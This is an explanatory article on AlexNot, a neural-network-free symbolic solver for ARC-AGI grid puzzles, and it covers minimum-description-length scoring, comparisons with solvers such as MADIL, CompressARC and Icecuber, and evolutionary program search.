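# AlexNot, a symbolic ARC-AGI solver without neural networks

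## What AlexNot is and what an ARC-AGI puzzle asks for

AlexNot is a computer program that solves the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks in which a solver must work out a new rule from a few examples. Nicky Case and Nora Danger presented it in December 2026. AlexNot searches for short programs that turn each example's "before" grid into its "after" grid, and people can read every program it finds. It has no neural network, the kind of software behind chatbots and most other well-known AI systems of the past decade.

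This account of AlexNot is based on the abstract and introduction of the paper that presents it, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). They report a score of 13.33% on the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the second benchmark in the series, at a cost of far less than a cent per puzzle. To find out what neural networks lack, they write, "let's see how far we can go with deep learning missing" (deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers). The name is presumably a play on AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the present boom. Case and Danger say explicitly that they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, in which people write down all the knowledge and reasoning as explicit rules or programs. They call AlexNot a proof of concept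 and argue for AI with a larger symbolic part than it has now.

Nicky Case is a Canadian game developer who makes interactive explanations of complicated subjects. Case's website lists *The Evolution of Trust*, a playable guide to the game theory of trust, and *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans*, a three-act introduction to AI safety.

Case and Danger released the code and the paper under CC0, which waives their copyright, so anyone may reuse either without asking. The code includes a web app that runs on the user's own computer. They wrote the paper's main text themselves, but disclose that Anthropic's Claude models, which are neural networks, helped with the code and the research. AlexNot itself uses no neural networks when it solves a puzzle.

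### One puzzle, from examples to answer

François Chollet, then at Google, introduced the puzzle format in 2019. A puzzle, or task, consists of pairs of grids. A grid is a rectangle of coloured cells, from 1×1 to 30×30, in up to ten colours. Two to six pairs serve as examples, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair (the input) into the second (the output). The solver must then supply the missing outputs for one or more test inputs. Every rule uses only concepts that nearly all people share from early life, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

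In ARC-AGI-2 task e3721c99, for example, coloured rectangles with holes in them serve as a key, and each of the other shapes takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*).

Someone new to the task sees only the grids. Suppose the first example has a blue rectangle with one hole, a red rectangle with two, and several grey shapes (the colours here are for illustration). In the output, the grey shapes keep their places and outlines, but those with one hole have turned blue and those with two have turned red. This suggests that one hole means blue and two holes mean red. In the second example, however, the one-hole rectangle is green, and the one-hole shapes turn green as well. A slightly more abstract rule fits both examples, which is that each grey shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. For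 the test input, the solver looks at the new rectangles, counts the holes in each grey shape and colours it to match.

Under the rules Chollet (2019) set in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the solver must choose the height and width of the output grid and get every cell right. A nearly correct grid gets no credit. Chollet originally allowed three attempts per test input, and ARC-AGI-2 allows two. ARC Prize (2025), the nonprofit foundation that now runs the benchmark, explains that some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and need a second guess, and that the extra attempt also makes up for accidental ambiguities and mistakes in the tasks.

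The puzzle above would be ambiguous if the shapes with more holes were also the larger ones, in the key and everywhere else in the examples. "Match by holes" and "match by size" would then fit the examples equally well but might colour the test shapes differently, so a careful solver would submit one answer for each rule.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

The 2019 version, now known as ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for about five years. The winning entry in its first public competition, in 2020, searched for programs and scored 20% on the hidden tasks. Over the next few years developers scaled up large language models, the neural networks that produce text, by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best ARC-AGI score in early 2024 was still around 34%, according to Chollet and colleagues. A system that adapted itself to each puzzle while solving it then won the 2024 competition with 53.5%,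 and shortly afterwards a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88%, at an estimated $20,000 per task.

The first version may also have tested computing power more than reasoning on nearly half its hidden tasks, which matters for judging a program like AlexNot. Between them, the 2020 entrants had solved 49% of these tasks, mostly by brute-force program search, in which the computer tries vast numbers of combinations of basic operations until one fits the examples.

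ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format with different puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, ARC Prize's web page for the benchmark, the foundation removed from the test sets every task that an entrant had solved in 2020. Case and Danger summarise this as the removal of all puzzles that brute force can solve, which slightly overstates it, because a better search or a faster computer may still solve tasks that the 2020 programs could not. ARC Prize acknowledges that brute force would eventually solve ARC-AGI, given unlimited time and resources.

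ARC-AGI-2 tasks also combine more ideas. In ARC-AGI-1 a single transformation, such as "objects fall down", was often enough. In one ARC-AGI-2 task the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. In another it has to place objects one after the other, with each position depending on the previous one. A third task involves stacking shapes at the left or right side of the grid, depending on the colour of their outlines. In the hole-counting puzzle the rectangles are symbols whose meaning exists only within that task. Each additional step lengthens the solution that a search program has to find, and the number of candidates multiplies with length.

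Scores fell sharply for both symbolic and neural solvers between the first and second versions of ARC-AGI. Icecuber, a program-search entry from 2020, fell from 17% to 1.6%, and a public version of o3 fell from 53% to 3%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found a smaller drop, two- to threefold, whether the solver was symbolic, neural or a mixture. AI has since improved greatly on grid puzzles. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize with 91.25% on hidden tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, so AlexNot's 13.33% is not a state-of-the-art score.

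People can solve these puzzles without training, though a typical person would fail a fair number of them. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public, and at least two people solved each task in the final test sets. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes, and people got 66% of the test grids they attempted right.

ARC Prize divides the tasks into a training set and three evaluation sets, which differ mainly in who has been able to see them.

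| Set | Tasks | Who can see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Everyone | Teaching a system the format and the basic concepts, with tasks from very easy to very hard |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize, and possibly a few companies whose models it has tested online | Public leaderboards, including the live one during a competition |
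| Private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize only | Final competition ranking |

The foundation balanced the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between them. A solver's scores on the three sets should therefore be comparable, as long as nobody has tuned it to particular tasks. AlexNot's headline score comes from the public set, where this is hardest to guarantee because any developer can study the puzzles and their answers.

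### Why new rules are hard for machines

Chollet built the benchmark around a definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, rather than the level of skill it already has. He considers skill by itself poor evidence of intelligence because developers can raise it as high as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, using an ability that would serve for many other things, but a chess program's strength may reflect only the intelligence of the people who made it. To compare two systems fairly, Chollet proposes giving them similar prior knowledge, setting a level of skill for both to reach, and seeing which needs less experience to get there. In an ARC-AGI task, the experience is the handful of example pairs, and the skill is the rule.

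The definition corresponds to an older distinction in psychology, which Case and Danger take from Raymond Cattell. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skills that someone has built up from problems already solved, which they use to recite the multiplication table, for example. Fluid intelligence is the ability to understand and solve unfamiliar problems efficiently, such as picking up an unknown card game by watching a few rounds. Without the word "efficiently", a machine that blindly tried every possible answer would count as intelligent.

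It is open to dispute whether coloured grids are a good measure of all this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's approach ties general intelligence so tightly to one class of abstraction puzzle that the benchmark may measure only a knack for that class. *PotARCin* (2026) argues that a solver that produces the right grid may not have acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related problems. From the start, Chollet called his predictions about what an ARC solver could do elsewhere "highly speculative", and he named unintelligent shortcuts as the thing most likely to prove him wrong. Despite the benchmark's name, Case and Danger regard it as a test for the bare minimum of fluid intelligence. They compare its place in reasoning research to that of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that students have long used to try out their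 first image-recognition programs. On that reading, a score of 13% is a sign of some fluid intelligence but little evidence of how far it extends.

Case and Danger place the two main traditions of building AI at the ends of a spectrum. At the symbolic end, people write facts, skills and rules of thumb directly as code. This approach dominated the field's early decades, and according to Chollet, AI textbooks often left out learning altogether until the mid-1980s. At the neural end, developers build in very little. They start with a network of numerical weights and adjust them step by step until the network's outputs fit a huge number of examples. Case and Danger compare the two, "very loosely", to logic and intuition. Symbolic AI is rigorous but inflexible, and neural AI is the reverse.

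Neuro-symbolic AI covers any system that combines neural networks with symbolic methods. For instance, a neural network might suggest likely programs while ordinary code checks each one against the examples. The boundary between neural and symbolic systems has recently become harder to draw. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has campaigned for such hybrids for years. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he declared himself vindicated because OpenAI's model had written compact symbolic descriptions of the interactive games in ARC-AGI-3. He added that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was.

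Symbolic systems and neural networks both do well on crystallized intelligence, which draws on knowledge already acquired. Programmers write that knowledge into symbolic systems, and neural networks learn it from training data. Neither can rely on it to solve ARC-AGI puzzles.

No two tasks share a rule, so even flawless code for the hole-counting puzzle would be useless on every other task, including the hidden ones. A neural network has too few examples to learn from. A large network has millions or billions of weights, and countless settings of those weights would get three pairs of grids right. Most of those settings would give nonsense on the test input. A million pairs would rule out most of the wrong ones, but the solver gets at most six.

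Case and Danger say only that this is too little data for *traditional* deep learning. The strongest neural entries have found ways around the shortage. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) credit the top scores in both the 2024 and 2025 competitions to test-time training, in which a network already trained on many other puzzles keeps adjusting its weights on the examples of the task it is solving. The 2025 winner also relied heavily on synthetic training data.

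### Three principles, one program

In symbolic AI, a programmer who cannot write the rule in advance can still write the pieces that rules are made of and have the computer combine them. Chollet sketched such a solver in 2019. It would start from a small programming language of basic operations and generate candidate programs that turn the example inputs into the example outputs. It would then rank the candidates by a criterion such as simplicity and use the top three to answer the test. He did not expect picking the simplest program that fits to be enough by itself.

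AlexNot is recognisably a solver of this family. The paper's title names three principles, which Case and Danger take from cognitive science, and each corresponds to a part of the program.

"Understanding is compression" means that someone who understands a set of examples can describe them briefly, because a short rule replaces a long list of particulars. AlexNot scores rules by how well they compress the examples and looks for the best ones. "Problem-solving is search" means that solving a problem consists of trying possible solutions and moving towards the better ones. AlexNot does this with an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, alters and recombines them, and retains those that score well. "Intuition is pattern-matching" means that a hunch comes from recognising something familiar, which suggests what to try first. AlexNot uses pattern-matchers, which are hand-written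 tests that detect features of the examples and steer the search.

The score can only rank candidates that the search has produced, and without hints from pattern-matchers the search would waste most of its time on hopeless ones. On the hole-counting puzzle, a pattern-matcher might detect that the shapes keep their outlines and change colour, so the search would begin with programs that recolour things. Early candidates might paint every shape blue or choose colours by position, and they would score badly because so many cells would be wrong. The search would vary and combine the better candidates until it found a program that counts holes and looks up the colour. A rival program could list the correct colour of every cell in the example outputs. It would make no errors, but it would score worse than the hole-counting program because it would be about as long as the grids themselves. It also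 couldn't produce an answer for the test grid, which the hole-counting program could.

Case and Danger describe AlexNot's output as an approximate Bayesian distribution, meaning a range of answers, each with an estimated probability. This suits a test that allows two attempts, because when "match by holes" and "match by size" both fit the examples, a solver with such a list can submit the two most probable grids.

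## Scoring a candidate rule by how well it compresses the examples

A program search produces many candidates, and most of them get at least some cells wrong. To compare a short program that makes mistakes with a longer one that makes none, a solver needs a single number that covers both length and mistakes. Description length is such a number. It counts the bits it takes to write the program down, plus the bits it takes to correct the program's mistakes on the examples:

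total description length = L(program) + L(errors | program)

The vertical bar stands for "given", because the corrections are for someone who already has the program. Lower totals are better.

Choosing among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so two options take one bit, four take two, and eight take three. Choosing one of ten colours for a cell takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A fractional number of bits makes sense when several cells are encoded together. Three cells have 1,000 possible colourings, so ten bits, which have 1,024 possible values, are enough for all three.

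### Mirror, copy or list

In an invented task with two examples, each output is the 3×3 input grid flipped left to right. Sending both outputs to a friend who already has the inputs takes 18 × 3.32 = 59.8 bits if all 18 cells are listed.

Suppose both people also have the same numbered list of 64 basic operations, or primitives, which includes "mirror". Naming one of the 64 takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The friend runs "mirror" on the inputs and gets both outputs exactly, so no corrections are needed and the total is 6 bits.

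"Copy" is on the list too, and naming it also takes 6 bits. Flipping a grid leaves the middle column unchanged, so copying gets those three cells right. If one row in each grid also reads the same in both directions, copying gets five of the nine cells right in each, leaving eight errors over the two grids. To correct each error, the sender has to state which of the 18 cells is wrong (4.17 bits) and which of the nine other colours belongs there (3.17 bits), for a total of about 7.3 bits.

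| Description | Program | Wrong cells | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every cell | none | – | 59.8 bits | 59.8 bits |
| "Mirror" | 6 bits | 0 | 0 | 6 bits |
| "Copy" | 6 bits | 8 | 58.7 bits | 64.7 bits |

"Copy" gets more than half of the cells right but still scores worse than using no program. A third example of the same size would add 29.9 bits to the list and none to "mirror".

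### Why the shortest description is also the most probable

A length in bits can be converted to a probability, and vice versa. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains the conversion through surprisal, which is −log₂ of an event's probability. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and an event with probability 1/64 has a surprisal of six bits. Conversely, if a solver gives each program of length L bits a prior probability (its probability before seeing the examples) of 2^(−L), a 6-bit program has a prior of 1/64.

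Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a program in the light of the examples:

P(program | examples) ∝ P(program) × P(examples | program)

Taking −log₂ of both sides turns the multiplication into addition:

−log₂ P(program | examples) = L(program) + L(errors | program) + constant

The constant is the same for every candidate, so the program with the lowest total is also the most probable one, and each bit of difference between two totals doubles the odds. "Mirror" and "copy" both have a probability of 1/64 before the examples are considered. The example outputs are certain if "mirror" is the rule, but if "copy" is the rule and something has garbled its output, the probability of exactly these eight errors is 2 to the power of −58.7. "Mirror" is therefore about 470 quadrillion times as probable.

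*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Jorma Rissanen. In 1964, Solomonoff proposed predicting data by considering every program that could have produced them and giving more weight to shorter programs. In theory this is the best possible predictor for any task, but no computer can carry it out, because there are infinitely many programs and there is no general method for determining which ones will finish running.

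The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that prints it. stillthinking's *Connections in Math* (2026) compares a million rolls of a ten-sided die with the first million digits of pi. The two files look alike in every statistical test, but a three-line program can print the digits of pi, while the die rolls have to be sent in full. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Finding a short program proves that a file is compressible, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the file is incompressible.

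Rissanen made the idea practical in 1978 with the principle of minimum description length, which is to pick the model with the shortest total description from a class chosen in advance. This method can find only the best model in that class, and the search may miss even that. AlexNot is limited in the same way, since it can find only programs that its language can express and its search can reach.

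### Setting the prices

The principle leaves the builder of a solver to decide how to encode everything, including errors. Correcting the eight errors of "copy" one by one uses more bits than necessary. The sender could first state that there are eight of them (4.2 bits), then which of the 43,758 possible sets of eight cells they occupy (15.4 bits), and then the eight colours (25.4 bits). This brings the total for "copy" to 51 bits, less than the list of cells. "Mirror" also needs 4.2 bits to state that it has no errors, but its total is still much lower. Among weaker candidates, such details can determine which ones a search keeps.

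The formula works less well when a program leaves a single error. Suppose that a 6-bit program gets one cell wrong, for a total of 13.3 bits, and that a second step would fix it. The step adds 6 bits, plus 3.3 bits to specify a colour, which brings the exact program to 15.3 bits. The program with the mistake has the lower total, so the plain formula ranks it higher. ARC-AGI gives no credit for a nearly correct grid, yet a solver that followed the formula strictly would choose the program that gets an example wrong over the one that gets them all right.

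Ferré (2025), in *MADIL*, a paper on a symbolic ARC solver of that name, avoids this problem by multiplying the number of bits needed to encode the examples by a factor, normally 100. He argues that the examples deserve more weight because they are only a small sample of all the grid pairs that obey the rule. At a factor of 100, the mistaken program above would take about 740 bits in total, and the exact one would still take 15.3. MADIL lost 6 of the 71 tasks on which Ferré tested his settings when the factor was 1, and none when it was 10. The weighted totals no longer translate into true probabilities, because a factor of 100 in effect counts each example a hundred times.

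The parts of a program also need code lengths. The easiest method is to count log₂ of the number of options as the bits for each step, as with the 64 primitives. Doubling the list to 128 then adds one bit to every step of every program. The larger list may still shorten the total description, because a rule that takes three steps in the smaller language (18 bits) may take one step in the larger one (7 bits).

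Ferré's MADIL has a more refined way of counting bits. It first uses 2 log₂ n + 1 bits to encode the size of a program with n symbols. It then adds log₂ of the number of valid programs of that size, and finally the bits for the particular constants and variables. Where the program needs a colour, the only options are colours, so the choice takes few bits. Some options can also be treated as more likely than others. Black is the usual background in ARC grids, so MADIL uses fewer bits for a black background than for a pink one.

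The neural program-learning system in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) instead multiplies the error by a factor greater than 1 for every step in the program, so the penalty grows exponentially with length. That suits a neural system, whose error never quite reaches zero. It would not suit a symbolic solver, where the error can be exactly zero. Zero times any penalty is still zero, so a ten-step program that fits the examples exactly would tie with a one-step program, such as "mirror", that also fits them exactly.

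The most important decision is which primitives to include. "Mirror" takes 6 bits only because the language includes it as a primitive. Without it, a program would have to reverse each row, and the same rule would be several times as long. In Kolmogorov's theory, the choice of language matters little for long files, because switching to another general-purpose language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two. But a translator of even 100 bits is longer than a list of all 18 cells in the example, so on puzzles this small, what counts as simple depends almost entirely on the language.

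A well-chosen language can therefore hide much of the programmer's own intelligence, and Chollet meant his definition of intelligence to guard against this. As a safeguard, Ferré designed MADIL using only the training tasks and never looked at the evaluation tasks.

People also have their own sense of what is simple, and ARC's puzzles were written for people. Ferré cites a psychological study in which people had the most trouble with tasks about logic and symmetry. These tasks are the easiest for solvers built from grid transformations. A flip may be one simple operation for a program but still take a person some effort to spot.

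### Error, complexity and two more priors in AlexNot

Case and Danger divide AlexNot's score into error ("negative accuracy") and complexity ("negative simplicity"), which correspond to the two terms of description length. Under the heading "Compression Is Not All You Need", they argue that compression isn't sufficient and add two more "simplicity-priors", one for language and one for perception. A prior is a solver's bias toward some rules over others before it processes the examples.

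Presumably the language prior favours rules that are easy to put into words, and the perception prior favours rules about things that people see at a glance. Some evidence suggests that both would help on ARC. Ferré describes an experiment in which one participant saw a task's examples and wrote a short description of the rule. Another participant, who saw only the description and the test input, then had to build the output. This worked for most of the training tasks. The descriptions were mostly about objects, which a typical program of grid transformations does not have.

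The rule for the hole-counting puzzle fits in one short sentence, "Give each shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes." Expressing it cell by cell takes code to find the shapes, trace their edges, recognise enclosed areas and count them. A solver that ranked rules only by the length of such code would prefer many rules that no puzzle author would think of.

In a blog post about their solver, Liao and Gu ask, "Can lossless information compression by itself produce intelligent behavior?" They offer the solver's results as evidence that it can.

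### Three solvers that compress

Among them, MADIL is the most similar to AlexNot, since it is symbolic and people can read its programs. It describes the inputs as well as the outputs. In task 47c1f68c, for instance, lines in a separator colour divide the input into four quarters, one of which contains a shape. MADIL's program takes the shape, recolours it to match the lines, and unfolds it symmetrically to make the output. MADIL builds the program step by step, starting with a model in which both grids are completely unknown. At each step it tries refinements such as "this grid has a background colour" and keeps the one that shortens the total description most.

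The score can therefore be used to direct the search as well as to evaluate the finished program. Ferré reports that correct programs for the evaluation tasks had 15 symbols on average and up to 46, while brute-force searches usually stop at a depth of three or four. MADIL found 54 of its 69 solutions on those tasks on its first pass, without backtracking. But the score can also direct the search away from a solution. Ferré examined 62 training tasks that MADIL should have been able to solve but didn't, and in 21 of them the path to the solution included a step that made the description longer.

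MADIL solved 32.1% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, 15.1% of the public evaluation tasks and 7.0% of the private ones. Icecuber, a brute-force solver, solved 44.7%, 30.8% and 20.6%. MADIL's efficient scoring did not make up for what its language lacked, such as spirals, overlapping objects and if-then rules. Still, MADIL solved 16 evaluation tasks that Icecuber could not.

Liao and Gu apply the principle to a neural network. They consider programs that print an entire puzzle, with any grid in place of the missing test output. They argue that the shortest such program should print the correct grid, because following the puzzle's rule takes fewer bits than departing from it. Searching through all programs is not feasible, so they fix most of the program in advance. Its core is a small network with 76,000 adjustable weights that turns random noise into colour probabilities for every cell.

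The solver CompressARC tries to keep two lengths short. The first is the amount of information it must put into the noise to make the network draw this particular puzzle, and the second is the number of bits needed to correct the known cells afterwards. These are the program and error terms again, but in a form that changes smoothly with the weights. CompressARC can therefore reduce their sum by gradient descent, making many small adjustments in the direction that lowers the total. It starts from scratch on each puzzle and uses no data from other puzzles.

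One puzzle shows how the rule emerges. Light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on which side of the grid it is on. After 50 steps the network had the lines in the right places, after 200 it was drawing blobs of colour between them, and after 350 most of the blobs had the right colour. Meanwhile, 14 of the 18 parts of its input had stopped carrying any information. The other four held the line positions and a table matching directions to colours, which is roughly what a person would write down. In some repeat runs the compression went too far and one of those four parts also lost its information, and the solver then usually failed.

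CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks and 34.75% of the training tasks. A standard image network trained on the same few grids solved 0.75%. The comparison overstates what compression contributed, because Liao and Gu also carefully designed their network for ARC puzzles, for example by making it treat rotated, flipped and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike. The sum they minimise also leaves out the network's weights. Even at one bit each, the weights would take up more space than the largest possible puzzle with three examples. The result supports choosing the shortest code for a given network, which is a narrower claim than choosing the shortest program overall.

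The network's design also sets limits, much as a list of primitives does. A Hacker News discussion of the work, *ARC-AGI without pretraining* (2025), quotes a list of things CompressARC cannot do, including counting, rotation and reflection, so it would not be able to solve the 6-bit "mirror" task.

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde, 2026) uses a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. It learns from many puzzles together, including the examples of the evaluation tasks, and takes an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* (N8python) reports that another small transformer has since scored 47.75% on the same ARC-AGI-1 evaluation.

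| Solver | Learns from | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADIL (symbolic) | One puzzle at a time | 15.1% | Up to 3 minutes per task on an ordinary processor |
| CompressARC (neural) | One puzzle at a time | 20% | About 20 minutes per task on a graphics card |
| Vakde's transformer (neural) | All puzzles together | 44% | 1.5 hours for the training run |

When Vakde trained the transformer on each task separately, its score dropped from 44% to 20%, the same as CompressARC's, so more than half of the original score depended on what the network could carry over between puzzles. A symbolic solver gets the equivalent from its primitives, which a person chose after looking at many tasks. Using a simpler code for each cell's position lowered the transformer's score almost as much, to 24%.

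Training a network to predict cells is a form of compression, because it reduces the average surprisal. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, Vakde's account of an earlier version of the network, reports 27.5% on ARC-AGI-1. That version learned to predict both the input and output grids, while the newer one predicts only the outputs. Vakde noticed that the newer network had higher prediction error on both training and test data but solved more puzzles. This is weak evidence that better compression can give worse answers, because the newer network was also larger and had several other improvements, and it still scored about 40% when Vakde added input prediction back.

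### When a short rule fits and is still wrong

The main objection to this kind of scoring is that a short program can fit all two or three examples and still be the wrong rule. However, a program that compresses the examples well is very unlikely to fit them by chance. In the mirror task, there are 10¹⁸ possible ways to colour the two outputs. The 64 primitives make only 4,160 programs of one or two steps, so the chance that any of them would match a random pair of outputs is about four in 10¹⁵. With ten steps there are about 10¹⁸ programs, roughly one for each possible pair of outputs, so one could easily fit by chance. But a ten-step program takes 60 bits, slightly more than the list of cells, so it doesn't compress the examples.

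The wrong rules that cause trouble fit a real pattern in the examples. In one ARC-AGI-1 task, the solver has to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. In the first two examples, the odd shape is also the furthest to the right, so "colour the rightmost shape red" works just as well and is simpler. The third example rules this out, but without it, a solver that chose the shortest rule would have picked the wrong one.

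Many people were misled by the rightmost shape, according to *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took wrong answers from 1,387 people and had a language model edit the correct program for each task until it produced the same wrong answer. This worked for about half of the answers. On the training tasks, the programs that reproduced the mistakes were 19% shorter than the correct ones. Part of this difference came from the method, which can shorten a program but not lengthen it. But when the researchers ran it on correct answers as a check, the programs were only 5% shorter, so people's mistakes do seem to come from rules that are too simple.

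Most of those rules would have failed a check against the examples. Only 1.7% of the mistakes that LeGris and colleagues could model came from a rule that fitted every example but failed on the test. Another 21% came from rules that fitted some of the examples, often just the first one or two, as if people had found something that worked and stopped checking. A computer can check every example with very little computation, and the error term in the score penalises each one the rule gets wrong.

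The mistakes that remain after a machine checks its rules against the examples are harder to catch, because these rules fit every example but fail on the test. Rules that fitted every example made up 6.7% of the errors of Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model in the study. MADIL found 69 programs that fitted all the examples of an evaluation task, but 12 of them failed on the test. Giving errors more weight cannot help here, because these programs make none on the examples.

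Ferré looked at training tasks where this had happened and mostly blames "spurious expressions", roundabout formulas that happen to give the right numbers. He argues that a proper measure of length should have penalised such contrived-looking formulas heavily, so the code lengths need revising. This is reasonable, but it would make the compression principle hard to refute, since a solver's designer could blame any failure on the code lengths. The fair test is to fix the code lengths on one set of tasks and count the failures on another.

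Some wrong rules come from compressing the examples too much. In task 47c1f68c, every example grid has a black background, and a program that states this gets a shorter description of the inputs. But the correct rule works on any background, and a program that requires black would fail on a test grid with a green one. After its search, MADIL therefore removes every detail of the input description that isn't needed to get the examples right. During the search, it also checks that a candidate can describe the test input, which the solver is allowed to see. Without these two steps, it lost 6 of the 71 tasks. Case and Danger's extra priors are another possible remedy, since a contrived formula is usually hard to put into words.

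Sometimes the examples don't determine the rule. If the top and bottom rows were identical in both inputs of the mirror task, rotating the grids 180 degrees would give the same outputs as flipping them left to right. "Rotate" would then tie with "mirror" at 6 bits and no errors. The solver can submit both answers in its two attempts if its search has kept both programs.

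## Searching for programs and keeping more than one

There are too many possible programs to test them all, which would be the surest way to find the best one. A language of 100 primitives allows 100 programs of one step, 10,000 of two steps and 100 million of four. AlexNot takes about 30 seconds of processor time per task, according to Case and Danger. At an assumed 100,000 checks a second, a solver would test 3 million programs in that time. That is 3% of the four-step programs and 0.03% of the five-step ones. Each further step takes a hundred times as much computing, so a faster machine helps only a little.

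Real languages can be larger. ARC-DSL, a hand-written language for these puzzles, has 160 primitives (lewish, 2025, *ARC-AGI 2025*), which makes 655 million possible four-step programs. Many primitives also have settings. "Recolour", for instance, needs an old colour and a new one, so it has 90 versions. But many programs do the same thing. For example, mirroring a grid twice leaves it unchanged, just as doing nothing would.

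### Enumeration and random sampling

Enumeration means testing programs in order, usually from shortest to longest. In that order, no shorter program can fit all the examples than the first one found. If no program of up to four steps fits, the rule needs either more steps or a primitive the language lacks. lewish calls enumeration "horribly inefficient".

Johan Sokrates Wind won the 2020 competition with Icecuber, the best-known enumerator. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) explains how it works. Wind wrote 142 functions that each turn one grid into another. Icecuber applies them to the input grids and then to the results, and stores the grids it makes in a graph. If two chains of functions lead to the same grid, they can share one entry, so Icecuber doesn't have to extend both. If no stored grid matches the example output, Icecuber stacks several stored grids to get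 as close as it can.

On tasks about moving or recolouring objects, Icecuber stored an average of about 2.2 million different grids before it found a solution, according to *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2022). For comparison, 142 functions make 2.9 million chains of three. The same paper presents ARGA, which first divides the grid into objects and needed about a thousandth as many entries. ARGA solved slightly fewer tasks than Icecuber, except where objects had to move. Icecuber also had a head start that these counts leave out, because Wind developed its functions by first solving 200 tasks by hand.

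Random sampling is even simpler. The solver draws programs at random and tests each one, so it isn't confined to short programs, but it may draw the same program twice. It works much better if programs that are likely to solve the task come up more often. Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o language model write 2,048 programs per task and scored 43% on ARC Prize's public leaderboard. ARC Prize (2024) reports that each doubling of computing added about the same number of percentage points to the accuracy of Greenblatt's solver, a log-linear relationship.

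Neither method uses near misses. If a program gets everything right except one colour, an enumerator discards it and tries the next.

### One generation of an evolutionary search

An evolutionary search builds new programs from earlier ones that came close to fitting. Montesanto (2025) describes the usual loop in *Design and development of program synthesis approaches*, a master's thesis on ARC. The computer creates a population of random programs and scores them. It selects some of the better ones as parents, combines parts of them into new programs, makes random changes to these, and replaces weaker members of the population with the results. It then repeats the process from the scoring step until a program fits or time runs out.

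Take an invented task with 10×10 grids. The input has a black background, a red shape of eight cells and a green shape of four cells, both in the left half. In the output the grid is mirrored, the green shape has gone and the red one is blue. The correct program has three steps: mirror, delete green, recolour red as blue. An early population might include these programs:

| Program | Wrong cells out of 100 |
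|---|---|
| Paint everything black | 8 |
| Mirror | 12 |
| Delete green | 16 |
| Recolour red as blue | 20 |
| Copy the input | 20 |

Many searches select parents through small tournaments, drawing a few programs at random and choosing the best. Recombination, or crossover, then joins part of one parent to part of another. If "mirror" wins one tournament and "delete green" wins another, crossover could produce "mirror, delete green", which has eight wrong cells.

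Mutation then makes a small random change, such as adding or removing a step, replacing a primitive or altering a setting. It might add "recolour red as yellow", which leaves the score at eight because the shape is still the wrong colour. In the next generation, another mutation could change yellow to blue in that step, and the program would fit.

Partial credit makes this faster than guessing. If every correct step lowered the error, a solver could try all 100 primitives, keep the best one, and do the same for the second and third steps. That would take 300 checks, compared with a million to test every three-step program. In the example, though, recolouring alone doesn't lower the error, because the shape is still in the wrong place. "Paint everything black" has the best score in the table, although it erases everything the correct program needs. A solver that kept only the best program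 would get stuck with that one, but a solver with a population can keep "mirror" as well.

In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026) measured how much evolution and partial credit contribute. Their solver, FairlySymbolic, is an evolutionary search with no neural network, similar in kind to AlexNot. They ran it and three weakened versions on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, with 120 seconds per task.

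| Search | Tasks with all examples right | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution with partial credit | 212 | 184 |
| Evolution, counting only perfect examples | 158 | 153 |
| Random programs, then local improvements | 98 | 107 |
| Random programs only | 74 | 92 |

The random searches solved more tasks than they fitted because a program can fail on an example and still get the test right. Evolution with partial credit did best, even though its score took longer to compute and it ran only about two-thirds as many generations as evolution with the simple count. Random programs with local improvements solved more than half as many tasks as evolution with partial credit, so a good part of FairlySymbolic's score must come from its language, which offers 55 types of action.

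### What to give partial credit for

ARC-AGI counts only perfect grids, so the designer of a search needs a finer score. The share of mismatched cells, which *ConceptSearch* (2024) calls the "trivial" choice, can be badly misleading. Montesanto tried to evolve programs for 400 tasks and completely solved three, although about 15% of the test grids were at least 95% correct. One program failed with 97% of the cells correct.

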